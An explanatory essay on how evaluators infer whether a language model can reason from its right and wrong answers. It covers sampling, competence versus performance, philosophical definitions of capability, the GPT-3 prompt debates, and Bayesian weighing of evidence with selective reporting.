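# What correct and incorrect answers show about a language model's capacity to reason

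## What does an evaluator see, and what must be inferred?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Evaluators give the model questions and mark its answers. They can't observe directly whether it can reason, so they infer this from the marks. Reasoning here means reaching an answer through the relations stated in a problem, rather than by recalling the answer or following an accidental cue. The inference is unreliable because a right answer may come from memory, a shortcut or luck, and a wrong one may come from odd wording or a mismatch of format.

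Suppose Amy is in front of Bob, and Bob is in front of Cal. Is Amy in front of Cal? The expected answer is yes. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) tests six models on larger ordering problems of this kind, some with more than a thousand names in the line. If a model prints "yes", how much the evaluator learns depends on how the model reached that answer.

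### From prompt to answer

The prompt is all the text that goes into a model. It includes the question, any instructions and examples, and often a system prompt, which is an opening block of instructions that the user does not see. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network, in effect a very large formula with internal numbers set during training, then takes in the tokens and calculates a probability for each token that might come next.

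The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the phrase "So long and thanks for" as an example. Its illustrative model gives the next word "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the network again, which now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The chance of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. This repeats until the network produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

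Picking a token at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. If the network gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3 after the Amy question (invented figures), an evaluator who asks once has a 30% chance of seeing "no". Two evaluators who each ask once with the same prompt will get different answers 42% of the time.

Temperature is a setting that changes the odds before the draw. The network's raw output for a token w is a number z(w), and the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, gives the rule that turns these numbers into probabilities at temperature T:

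P(w) = exp(z(w)/T) / Σ exp(z(w′)/T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens w′. At T = 1, the probabilities in the Amy example stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At T = 0.5, the probability of "yes", the likelier token, rises to about 0.84, and at T = 2 it falls to about 0.60. High temperatures shift probability towards rare tokens, which makes the text worse. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) prints a passage that Mistral-7B produced at temperature 3. It starts with a professor on the telephone and has stopped making sense by the second sentence.

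Evaluators can also avoid chance with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. But a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 will then print the same word every time, so the evaluator can no longer tell a near-tie from a settled answer by reading the output. If the model is commercial and its maker keeps the network private, the evaluator often sees only the printed words.

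A model uses this same loop for both remembering and reasoning. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it puts a high probability on "Charles" and then on "Darwin". Jurafsky and Martin attribute this to its training text, which contains many questions followed by answers and many pages about Darwin. The model generates the "yes" to the Amy question in the same way, one token at a time. Any difference between remembering and reasoning lies in what the network computes before the word appears, and an evaluator can't detect it from the word itself.

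Tests often use either few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the question, or zero-shot prompting, which gives none. For the Amy problem, a few-shot prompt might first state that Dee is in front of Eve and Eve is in front of Flo, ask whether Dee is in front of Flo, and give the answer "yes". The examples change only the text that the network continues, not its internal numbers. Jurafsky and Martin think that the main benefit of examples is to convey the task and the format of the answer, and they cite experiments in which even examples with wrong answers improved results. So a model that does better after a few examples has not necessarily learned the rule from them, since they may only have made clear that the evaluator wanted a single word.

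A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Researchers first obtained these steps by including worked solutions in the few-shot examples, and developers now train models to produce them by default. The steps influence the answer because the model predicts each new word from the text so far, including what it has already written. Once the model has written that Amy is ahead of Bob and Bob is ahead of Cal, that sentence is part of the text from which it predicts "yes" or "no".

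### Benchmarks and scores

Since one answer can be a fluke, evaluators ask many questions. A benchmark is a collection of test questions with agreed answers. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of questions it gets right. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, including medicine, law and computer science.

Jurafsky and Martin call accuracy at answering questions a useful proxy for a model's factual knowledge "or its ability to reason". But a score of 80% doesn't show how much is due to knowledge, how much to reasoning, and how much to other factors. One such factor is data contamination. Many benchmarks are on the open web, where developers also collect training text, so a model may have been trained on the questions, which inflates its score. Jiang and Zhai object more generally that a single accuracy figure combines language understanding,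 memorization, shortcuts and genuine reasoning. Adding more questions makes the score less dependent on chance, but it doesn't correct for a shortcut that works on all of them.

### Competence and performance

Linguists faced this problem long before language models existed. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. A recording of ordinary speech is full of false starts, broken rules and changes of plan. Chomsky attributed these to memory limits, distraction and error, which he considered irrelevant to grammar, and he held that performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker unaffected by them. A linguist therefore has to infer the system of rules from this imperfect record.

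In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) extends the distinction to machines, mainly programs that classify images. He describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows how to conjugate the verb. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, yet in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone thinks they expected the floating object to fall, and that they drop toys because they lack control of their hands.

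He does not use the distinction to excuse every failure, and he gives chimpanzees as an example. A chimpanzee raised among people never learns to speak English, but that might be because of its vocal tract. So one project taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Signing removed the obvious obstacle, so Nim's failure made it much safer to conclude that the capacity was missing.

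A student can pass an exam by cheating, without knowing the material, or know the material but panic and fail. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give both examples in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, and complain that researchers evaluating language models consider the first possibility far more often than the second. They also define performance and competence without requiring a machine to "know" anything. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. In plain terms, competence is a model's capacity, meaning what it is able to do, as distinct from what it did on one occasion. It is harder to say which conditions count as ideal, and the answer affects what "able" means.

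The comparison with people has limits. Chomsky could assume that speakers knew their language and ask what form that knowledge took, whereas an evaluator of a language model is asking whether the model has the capacity to reason at all. Teachers also know a lot about how students learn, cheat and panic. Millière and Rathkopf point out that experiments on people rely on many such background assumptions, and that we can't take for granted that these hold for language models.

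### Four cases

Capacity may be present or absent, and the answer right or wrong, which makes four combinations.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacity present** | The student knows the material and passes | The student knows the material, panics and fails |
| **Capacity absent** | The student cheats and passes | The student never learned the material and fails |

An evaluator with a reliable answer key can see which column an answer belongs in but must infer the row. All four combinations can arise on the Amy problem in fairly ordinary ways.

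When a model with the capacity to reason answers correctly, it infers its "yes" from both statements together, that Amy is ahead of Bob and that Bob is ahead of Cal.

A model without the capacity can give the same answer for several reasons. If it answers "yes" or "no" at random, it is right half the time. Its training data may have included this puzzle or one like it. It may also tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. Jiang and Zhai found this tendency in GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, when they replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right". Half of the correct answers were "yes", but in the original wording of the problems the model answered "yes" 78% of the time, and its accuracy was 70.9%. If nearly all of its answers were readable, it must have been right on about 99% of the questions whose answer was "yes" and only about 43% of the others. An evaluator who asked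 only questions like the Amy one would have seen very few errors.

A model can also reach the correct answer by a subtler shortcut. Every question in Jiang and Zhai's test is about the two people at the ends of the line, so a model needs only one sentence. Given that Amy is in front of somebody, it can infer that she is at the front end and answer "yes" without using the statement about Bob and Cal. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge the shortcut and accept that success on their problems does not show that a model followed the whole chain.

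Like the panicking student, a model may have the capacity and still answer wrongly. It may give "yes" a probability of 0.9 and still print "no" in one draw out of ten. Or it may reply "Amy stands ahead of Cal" to a scoring program that searches only for "yes" or "no"; Jiang and Zhai count unreadable answers as wrong in their accuracy figures. A model might also handle "Amy is in front of Bob" well but stumble on "Bob is behind Amy", which states the same fact. It might even reply "not necessarily", since the problem doesn't rule out that the three are standing in a circle. The marker would call that wrong, though the reasoning behind it is arguably better than the marker's. Causes like these, which affect success but aren't part of the capacity being tested, are called auxiliary factors.

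The last case is a model that lacks the capacity and fails. Such a model might only search the prompt for a sentence linking the two names in the question. When asked whether Amy is in front of Cal, it finds no sentence linking them and wrongly answers "no". When asked whether Cal is in front of Amy, it again finds nothing and answers "no", which is now correct even though the model's capacity hasn't changed.

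### Three questions

People often run together three questions that need different evidence.

The easiest question to settle is whether the model answered correctly, though this still requires an answer key that everyone accepts and a way of reading the reply. Accuracy suits problems with one clear answer. Even a puzzle about three people's positions can lack one if they could be standing in a circle, so the puzzle has to specify that they stand in a single line, facing the same way.

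To judge whether a model can do a kind of problem, an evaluator has to define the kind. Jiang and Zhai include every problem governed by the same ordering rule, however long the line and however the sentences are phrased. On the front-and-behind problems in their original wording, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 (at its minimal reasoning setting) got at least 94% right at every length up to 128 names. At 1,024 names, their accuracy was 77.5% and 76.0%, where guessing would earn 50%. Jiang and Zhai conclude that both models fail the condition for competence, which requires correct answers to all problems of this kind. That standard is severe, and most people without pencil and paper would fail it at much shorter lengths. A looser standard would credit the models with the ability to solve short lines and leave open whether they can solve long ones. Under either standard, a finite test can reveal failures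 but cannot establish that there are none beyond the cases it covered.

A model that shows a capacity under test conditions may not show it every time somebody relies on it. Suppose a model gets problems like Amy's right nine times in ten. Many people would say that it can do them, but a booking service that gives it 10,000 such questions a month should still expect about 1,000 wrong answers, assuming the test resembled the job. It may not have, because the service will run the model with its own system prompt and temperature, and its customers will describe their place in the queue in their own words.

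## What does it mean to say that a model can do something?

It is hard to say whether a model can do a task if it succeeded once and never again, or if it fails until somebody finds the right prompt. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) compare several definitions of capability, mostly using examples about adding two numbers.

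Before judging whether a model can do a task, an evaluator has to define what counts as doing it. In two-digit addition, each question is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it prints their sum. The evaluator can ask "What is 23 + 34?" or word the question differently, use different temperatures, and include solved examples or leave them out. Harding and Sharadin call these choices the background conditions and compare them to the lighting in a room where a man is trying to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

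### Success once, and success under some conditions

On the naive definition, a model can do a task if it answers a question correctly and cannot if it answers incorrectly. Harding and Sharadin test this definition on an imaginary program called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks every token uniformly at random. UNIFORM will eventually print "57" in reply to "What is 23 + 34?", and by the naive definition it can then add. The definition also wrongly implies that a model that adds well loses the ability when a typo in the question trips it up, and regains it when the typo is fixed.

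The definition they call orthodox is better. A model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the questions. They suspect that most people who work with these models have something like this in mind. The definition excludes UNIFORM, because no prompt makes random tokens reliably correct. A model that failed because of the typing mistake in its prompt still counts as able to do the task, because it succeeds with a clean prompt.

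The orthodox definition goes wrong when the prompt contains the answer. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model prints 57. The answer is correct, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add. This prompt alone doesn't satisfy the definition, since the same instruction fails on 23 + 35. But Harding and Sharadin count any rule for turning questions into prompts as a background condition, so an evaluator could work out each sum in advance and tell the model to output it. The model would then succeed on every pair, so under this definition any model that can copy a number can add.

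They conclude that a definition has to meet three requirements:

- **Reliability:** the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the capacity.
- **Competence versus performance:** the capacity can stay the same while results rise and fall with the prompt.
- **Non-coincidence:** the definition explains why accidental successes are not evidence of the capacity, and offers a way to identify them.

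The orthodox definition fails the last of these. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he has already seen them all with their labels, or because he sorts by wear and the forgeries happen to be worn. In both cases he would be reliable without being able to detect a forgery.

### Harding and Sharadin's conditional analysis

Harding and Sharadin's solution is to make the definition conditional. A model can do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it succeeds reliably across the questions when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model "tries", but they don't assume that it wants or intends anything.

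One proposed behavioural test for whether an output is directed at the task has two conditions. The output must change when the evaluator changes the prompt in a way that matters to the task, and it must stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If a model prints 57 because it is adding 23 and 34, it should print something else when 24 replaces 23, and it should still print 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 fails the first condition because it also prints 57 for 24 + 34. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 may print 57 by chance, but it will probably fail the second condition by printing a different number when the question is reworded.

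The test has to use changes that alter the correct answer. Replacing 23 + 34 with 24 + 33 changes the question, but a model that adds should still print 57. Sampling can also change the answer when the prompt stays the same, so an evaluator needs greedy decoding, or several draws per prompt, before attributing a different answer to a rewording.

A model can pass the test and still give wrong answers. If its sums are always one too high, it outputs 58 for 23 + 34, 59 for 24 + 34, and 58 again when the first question is reworded. Its outputs change with the numbers but not with the wording, so it counts as trying to add and failing.

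Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol. For addition it would run like this:

1. The evaluator fixes what counts as the task and as success, and generates many questions, say 100 pairs of numbers.
2. The evaluator chooses several sets of background conditions, such as the bare question, the question after three solved examples, and a different temperature.
3. Under each set, the evaluator gives the model all 100 questions and records the outputs.
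4. The evaluator checks each output with a test registered in advance, such as the behavioural test above, and throws away every output that is not directed at addition.
5. The evaluator marks the outputs that remain. If the model reliably succeeds on them under at least one set of conditions, it can add. If there is no such set, it cannot.

Discarding outputs separates two effects that a plain score combines. According to Harding and Sharadin, solved examples in the prompt make a model more likely to try the intended task, while a chain of thought makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. They apply the same distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model by rewarding answers people prefer. Such training makes a model produce hate speech far less often, but they think the model usually keeps the capacity to produce it and tries less often.

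### Problems with discarding answers

The step that removes irrelevant failures can also remove relevant ones. Suppose a model gets 60 of the 100 sums right, and all 60 answers pass the behavioural test, but 35 of its 40 errors change when the evaluator rewords the question. For example, it fails to carry when given 27 + 35 and prints 52, but prints 62 when asked for "the sum of 27 and 35". Because an irrelevant change in wording changed the output, the evaluator doesn't count 52 as an attempt at addition and discards it, even though failing to carry is a clear case of a failed attempt at addition. Discarding all 35 errors raises the model's score from 60% to 92% (60 out of 65).

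A claim that a model can add becomes hard to refute if the model's unstable errors never count. Harding and Sharadin reduce this problem by requiring evaluators to register the test in advance, and they warn that the evidence weakens as more outputs are discarded. They also accept that the behavioural test is only one way to apply their definition and will sometimes be inadequate. An evaluator using it should at least report both that 65 of the 100 outputs counted as attempts and that 60 of those 65 were successful, so that readers can see how many outputs were discarded.

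In the extreme case, the evaluator discards every output. UNIFORM's outputs change with every rewording, so the evaluator would keep practically none of them, and UNIFORM's success rate would be zero out of zero. In elementary logic, an "if" statement is true by default when its condition never holds. Under that reading, the definition would imply that UNIFORM can do addition and every other task. The obvious fix is to require a minimum number of attempts.

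Behaviour alone also can't always settle what an output is directed at. A program that looked up sums in a stored table would give the right answer for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin similarly think it would be fair to say that Kevin could detect forgeries if he had memorized every Ming vase there is. That seems reasonable for a question about getting sums right, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model reasons, because looking up an answer is not reasoning. Testing three-digit numbers would expose the table, but only by widening the task. Where no behavioural difference exists, Harding and Sharadin think evaluators may have to examine and alter the computations inside the network.

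### Which conditions count?

Both the orthodox definition and the conditional one require success only under "some" conditions. The "if" clause rules out a prompt that contains the sum, since the model could copy the answer without adding. It is less effective at ruling out a prompt that supplies the method. For example, an evaluator could instruct the model to add the units, write down the last digit, carry the rest and then add the tens. The model's answers would change with the numbers and stay the same when the question was reworded, but it's debatable how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the person who wrote out the method.

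One limit comes from the intended use. To learn what a chatbot can do for its customers, Harding and Sharadin would vary only what customers control, normally the wording of their messages, and hold everything else fixed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) avoids the word "some" altogether by using an average. A model M has a capability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is the score on question q with prompt p, E is the average over a range of questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline. The average has to be significantly above the baseline and must survive small rewordings. If a model adds correctly 95% of the time with one prompt out of ten and 5% of the time with each of the others, it passes the "some conditions" requirement easily, but its average is only 14%. The result does depend on which prompts go into the average, and somebody has to choose them. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for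 Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) also looks for a stable pattern, across groups of similar test items, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

The word also makes negative claims hard to establish. The last step of the protocol permits "cannot" only when no set of conditions works, but an evaluator who has tried five prompts without success has not shown that a sixth would fail.

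### Older objections to "if it tried"

Philosophers argued about conditional definitions of human ability for decades before anyone applied them to language models. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces the modern version to G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that a person can do something when they would do it if they chose to. J. L. Austin pointed out in 1956 that "can" sometimes means that a person has the ability, sometimes that they have the opportunity, and sometimes both. For example, a swimmer tied to a chair has the ability to swim but not the opportunity.

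The tied swimmer would fail if he tried, so Moore's definition wrongly implies that he cannot swim in any sense. Philosophers call an obstacle like the rope a mask because it prevents someone from using an ability without removing it. One possible repair is to add "if nothing interferes" to the definition. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, objects that all masks have in common only that they prevent success, so the repaired definition means little more than that people succeed unless something stops them. Harding and Sharadin handle masks by requiring success only under some conditions. Their example is a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful answer before the user sees it. The model behind the filter keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the ability in that deployment.

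Keith Lehrer's 1968 objection is harder to answer. Larry has such an aversion to red candy that he is unable to try to take a piece. If he did try, he would succeed, so the conditional is true, yet he can't take one. Harding and Sharadin admit that their definition has the same problem with a model so thoroughly trained that no prompt would make it try to produce hate speech. The training seems to have removed the ability, but it may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

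Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some suitable action be "practically available". Kittle thinks this kind of addition makes definitions based on trying circular, because trying to do something is already acting, so asking whether Larry can try just repeats the original question. Harding and Sharadin may be able to avoid the circularity in a way that a theory of people can't. They measure availability by the probability that the model will produce a text that counts as the action, and calculating that probability from the network doesn't require the word "can". But they still need to say how high the probability must be, since even UNIFORM gives every text some chance. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets a probability threshold for solving a problem, to separate stable capability from lucky guesses.

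### Ability as a matter of degree

Jaster replaces the single conditional with a success rate. On her view, a person has an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do the thing. She distinguishes this rate from a track record, which covers only what has actually happened. A benchmark score is a track record, and it is useful for estimating the success rate to the extent that the questions asked represent those the evaluator could have asked.

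Ability comes in degrees because success rates do. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better at predicting the weather than one who is right half the time. How good someone has to be before we say they "can" do something depends on the context. Quality may matter as well as frequency, since two pianists can both get through every piece while one of them plays badly. Jaster sketches a combined rate, mR + nA, in which R is reliability, A is the quality of the performances, and m and n are weights that vary with the context. On a test with one correct answer per question, n is zero.

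This fits language models well. GPT-4.1's accuracy on Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems fell when the lines of names got very long, and we don't have to reduce that decline to a yes or a no. The success view also covers models and people that never try. If the person doesn't have the intention in any relevant situation, I is zero, so there is no success rate and the condition is not met. Jaster uses this to explain why a patient in a coma can't raise her arm. It also provides the minimum number of attempts that Harding and Sharadin's definition needs to exclude UNIFORM.

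The difficulty is the word "intend". For abilities that need no intention, such as digestion, Jaster replaces intention with another trigger. For a language model, the trigger could be the question, but then every refusal counts as a failure. One could instead count only outputs that pass the behavioural test, but this brings back the problem of discarded errors. The table below uses the second approach.

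| Case | Naive definition | Orthodox definition | Harding and Sharadin | Jaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM prints 57 once by luck | Can add | Cannot | Cannot, if some attempts are required | Cannot |
| A model that adds well fails on one garbled prompt | Cannot | Can | Can | Can, if such prompts are rare |
| The prompt contains every sum and the model copies it | Can | Can | Not shown | Not shown |
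| Training has stopped the model from ever trying to add | Cannot | Cannot | Unclear | Cannot |

Counting across situations still requires choosing the situations, and the same choice may not suit everyone. Kittle imagines Mary, who can memorize a shuffled pack of cards only while listening to heavy metal, and Marty, who can do it only while listening to classical music. Testing them both in the same room would be unfair to at least one of them. Two models may likewise need different prompts, and Harding and Sharadin think that a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions that suit it best, as long as it is trying to do the task.

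### Where does the model end?

An evaluator never tests a neural network by itself. Other software has to split the prompt into tokens and sample the output. A commercial product may also have a system prompt, content filters, a search tool and a program that runs code. This surrounding software is called the harness, and what we can say the model can do depends on whether the harness counts as part of the model.

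Harding and Sharadin count only the network as the model and treat everything else, including the software that splits text into tokens, as background conditions. They regard this as largely a convention, chosen because researchers often vary the surrounding software while testing what they still call the same model. Their general rule is that it makes sense to count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. By this rule, outside testers who can never remove a company's system prompt have some reason to count it as part of the model, while the company's engineers do not. The two groups could then disagree about what "the model" can do without either being mistaken.

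The choice matters most when the harness performs part of the task. Suppose a network gets most sums of twenty-digit numbers wrong on its own but gets nearly all of them right when it can send them to a calculator. The calculator does the adding, while the network recognizes the sum and passes it on correctly, which is a different capacity. Yet if the calculator counts only as a background condition, then there are conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, and so the model can add twenty-digit numbers. The behavioural test does not rule out this conclusion, because the answers change with the numbers and stay the same under rewording. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating the combination as a new model when the surrounding software becomes especially complex. A calculator is hardly complex, so it is safer to name the whole system in the claim and say that the network can reliably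 add twenty-digit numbers with a calculator but not without one.

Further training also changes what the claim is about. It alters the network's internal numbers, which on Harding and Sharadin's convention produces a different model. They allow that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had the ability, and *The Master Key Hypothesis* likewise distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model from those that are absent. A claim about what a person can do with a model is different from a claim about the model alone. Inexperienced programmers may be able to write malware with a model's help even if the model can't write it by itself.

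## How much does one right or wrong answer prove?

Evaluators may define capacity differently, but their evidence is a collection of right and wrong answers. In 2020, people who had tried GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced that May, disagreed sharply about what such answers could prove. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so users had to write the beginning of a document that would naturally continue with the answer they wanted. Later models follow plain instructions and are far stronger, but the disagreement applies to any model that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

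### The dispute over GPT-3

In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis presented several failures as evidence that GPT-3 did not understand the world. In one prompt, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell anything because of a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another prompt, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are badly stained, and GPT-3 continued the story by having him decide to wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had learned only correlations between words.

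Marcus and Davis expected the reply that a better prompt would fix these errors, so they tried one. The new prompt stated that some mixtures are dangerous and others are safe, repeated the juice story, and gave two options, "dangerous" and "safe". GPT-3 correctly selected "safe". An optimist would say that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along and that the wording of the first prompt caused the error. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wordings will produce the right answer.

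The writer Gwern defended the optimist's view in *GPT 3*, an essay about experiments that began in June 2020. Gwern argued that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A failure may come from a badly written prompt, too few examples or poor sampling settings, so the question is "whether any prompt works". Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose but can hardly ace by accident. Part of the evidence came from Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored below chance on it in OpenAI's paper, but Gwern reported that better prompts raised the score above 70%.

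People on both sides also traded transcripts. A user of the online forum LessWrong gave GPT-3 the opening of a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, described in the prompt as a smart man who answers correctly. The user asked how many cookies there would be on three plates with one cookie each. GPT-3, writing as Hawking, answered eight. It then wrote the questioner's reply, correcting the answer to three. The user took this to mean that GPT-3 was more capable than its first answer suggested.

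The correction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question already contained the word "three". A program that only repeated a number from the question would have produced the same answer. Another user asked GPT-3 about four plates with two cookies each and tried about twenty times before it answered eight. Its usual answer was four, which was also in the question. Somebody then got eight by presenting the problem as a numbered textbook exercise.

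In 2022 a LessWrong user reported that GPT-3 could often tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was instead separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added "I don't know" as a third reply, put three solved examples in the prompt, and published every question he tried with that prompt. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, which is an unusual question but has an answer. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. From a very small sample, Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably.

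The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, objected to the idea behind Gwern's question. The post is an unfinished draft, and nostalgebraist no longer endorsed all of it when publishing it. nostalgebraist agreed with Gwern that prompts tend to underestimate what a model knows. GPT-3 was trained to predict what a writer would say next, including the writer's mistakes, so a wrong answer could be a good prediction. But after reading tens of thousands of samples from such models, nostalgebraist saw "no single, stable trove of skills" that they drew on as needed. On this view, if a model succeeds with one prompt and fails with another, the success doesn't show that the skill was present but hidden during the failure.

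One reader of the draft replied with an experiment in which GPT-3 sorted lists of five whole numbers. It was correct 28% of the time when the prompt described the task in ordinary English, 50% with ten solved examples, and 76% when the prompt imitated documentation for the Python programming language. Five different numbers can be arranged in 120 ways, so random shuffling would be right less than 1% of the time. Even the worst prompt did much better than chance. But accuracy varied so much between prompts that saying "GPT-3 can sort short lists" without describing the prompt would be misleading.

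### Weighing an answer with Bayes' rule

Whether a success proves more than a failure depends on two probabilities. The guess rate, g, is the probability that a model without the capacity answers correctly. The slip rate, s, is the probability that a model with the capacity answers incorrectly. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose a model either has the capacity or lacks it.

Bayes' rule is the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In terms of odds, it is:

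odds of capacity after the answer = odds before × P(answer | capacity) / P(answer | no capacity)

A model with the capacity answers wrongly with probability s, and a model without it answers correctly with probability g. A right answer therefore multiplies the odds that the model has the capacity by (1 − s)/g, and a wrong answer multiplies the odds that it lacks the capacity by (1 − g)/s.

A multiple-choice question with four options, clear instructions and a reliable scoring program could plausibly have a guess rate of 0.25 and a slip rate of 0.1. An open question with a huge number of possible answers, in a prompt that makes the task hard to recognize, might have a guess rate of 0.01 and a slip rate of 0.6. The last two columns of the table give the probability that the model has the capacity after one answer, for an evaluator who started at 50%.

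| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer | Probability after a right answer | Probability after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, good conditions (g = 0.25, s = 0.1) | 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 to 1 for | 0.75/0.1 = 7.5 to 1 against | 78% | 12% |
| Open answer, poor conditions (g = 0.01, s = 0.6) | 0.4/0.01 = 40 to 1 for | 0.99/0.6 = 1.65 to 1 against | 98% | 38% |

As Gwern described, a right answer to the open question is nearly conclusive evidence that the model can reason, while a wrong answer barely changes the odds. On the multiple-choice question, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one.

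A right answer is stronger evidence than a wrong one when (1 − s)/g is greater than (1 − g)/s, where s is the slip rate and g is the guess rate. This is the same as s(1 − s) > g(1 − g), or (s − g)(1 − s − g) > 0. The second factor is positive whenever a model with the capacity is more likely to answer correctly than one without it. So on such questions, a right answer is the stronger evidence exactly when the slip rate is higher than the guess rate. That was true of many of the prompts people wrote for GPT-3, and it is true when a sulking child takes an IQ test, but it usually isn't true of a well-run multiple-choice exam. A right answer is proof of capacity, rather than just evidence, only if the guess rate is zero.

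By the same rule, a right answer to the two-option version of the juice story can favour capacity by at most 2 to 1, even if the slip rate is zero, because the guess rate is about 0.5. Marcus and Davis were right not to be impressed by a right answer there. But the slip rate in the original version may have been high. It mentions an absentminded mistake and a drinker who can't smell, so it sounds like a story about poisoning, and a model that knew grape juice is harmless might still have continued it that way.

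The full record of Marcus and Davis's tests gives a better reason to doubt GPT-3. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), they also replaced the grape juice in the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. With temperature at zero, GPT-3's continuation sent the drinker to hospital all three times, and they marked each answer as a success. A model that ends every such story badly would also get all three right. Its guess rate on the three poisons is close to 1, so the successes are almost no evidence of reasoning. Only the grape juice version distinguishes it from a model whose answer depends on what is in the glass.

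The guess rate therefore depends on both the number of possible answers and what a model without the capacity would do instead of reasoning. In another example, Davis asked GPT-3 whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on April 8, 2024. It correctly answered yes, but it also answered yes for April 7, which was wrong.

### Searching for successes and failures

These ratios assume that the evaluator asked once and reported the result. Suppose the evaluator instead keeps asking until the model succeeds. If a model without the capacity has a 0.01 chance of success on each independent try, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 0.37, so its chance of succeeding at least once is about 0.63.

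A model with the capacity and a slip rate of 0.6 is practically certain to succeed at least once in 100 tries, but a model without it that guesses correctly 1% of the time has a 63% chance of doing the same. At least one success in 100 tries therefore favours capacity by only about 1.6 to 1, whereas a success on a single try favours it by 40 to 1. Readers who see one impressive transcript can't tell which ratio applies unless they know how many attempts came before it. Evaluators who report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, do at least state the number of attempts.

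Counting the right answers among all 100 would settle whether the model has the capacity as defined here. If exactly one was right, that is overwhelming evidence against it, because a model with the capacity should have gotten about 40 right.

Searching for failures can make a model look less capable than it is. A model that has the capacity to reason but a slip rate of 0.1 has a 0.88 probability of failing at least once on 20 independent questions. A critic who writes 20 such prompts and publishes only the worst reply will therefore usually be able to show a failure.

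Both kinds of search were common with GPT-3. A LessWrong discussion, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, lists ways casual users could fool themselves. They could undo a dull reply and try again, or stop at the first good one. They were more likely to share interesting transcripts than boring failures, and readers passed on the most interesting of those. One commenter argued that critics like to share bad samples even more, and that a bad prompt distorts the results far more than selecting good samples does. Another had started noting every retry and including some failed runs.

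Marcus and Davis ran 157 tests on GPT-3 and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They disclosed that they had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that used some version of GPT-3, and dropped those it answered reasonably, without keeping a record of them. They rightly called the totals "essentially meaningless". The individual failures are still real, but nobody can work out how often GPT-3 fails from questions chosen partly because a similar program had failed them.

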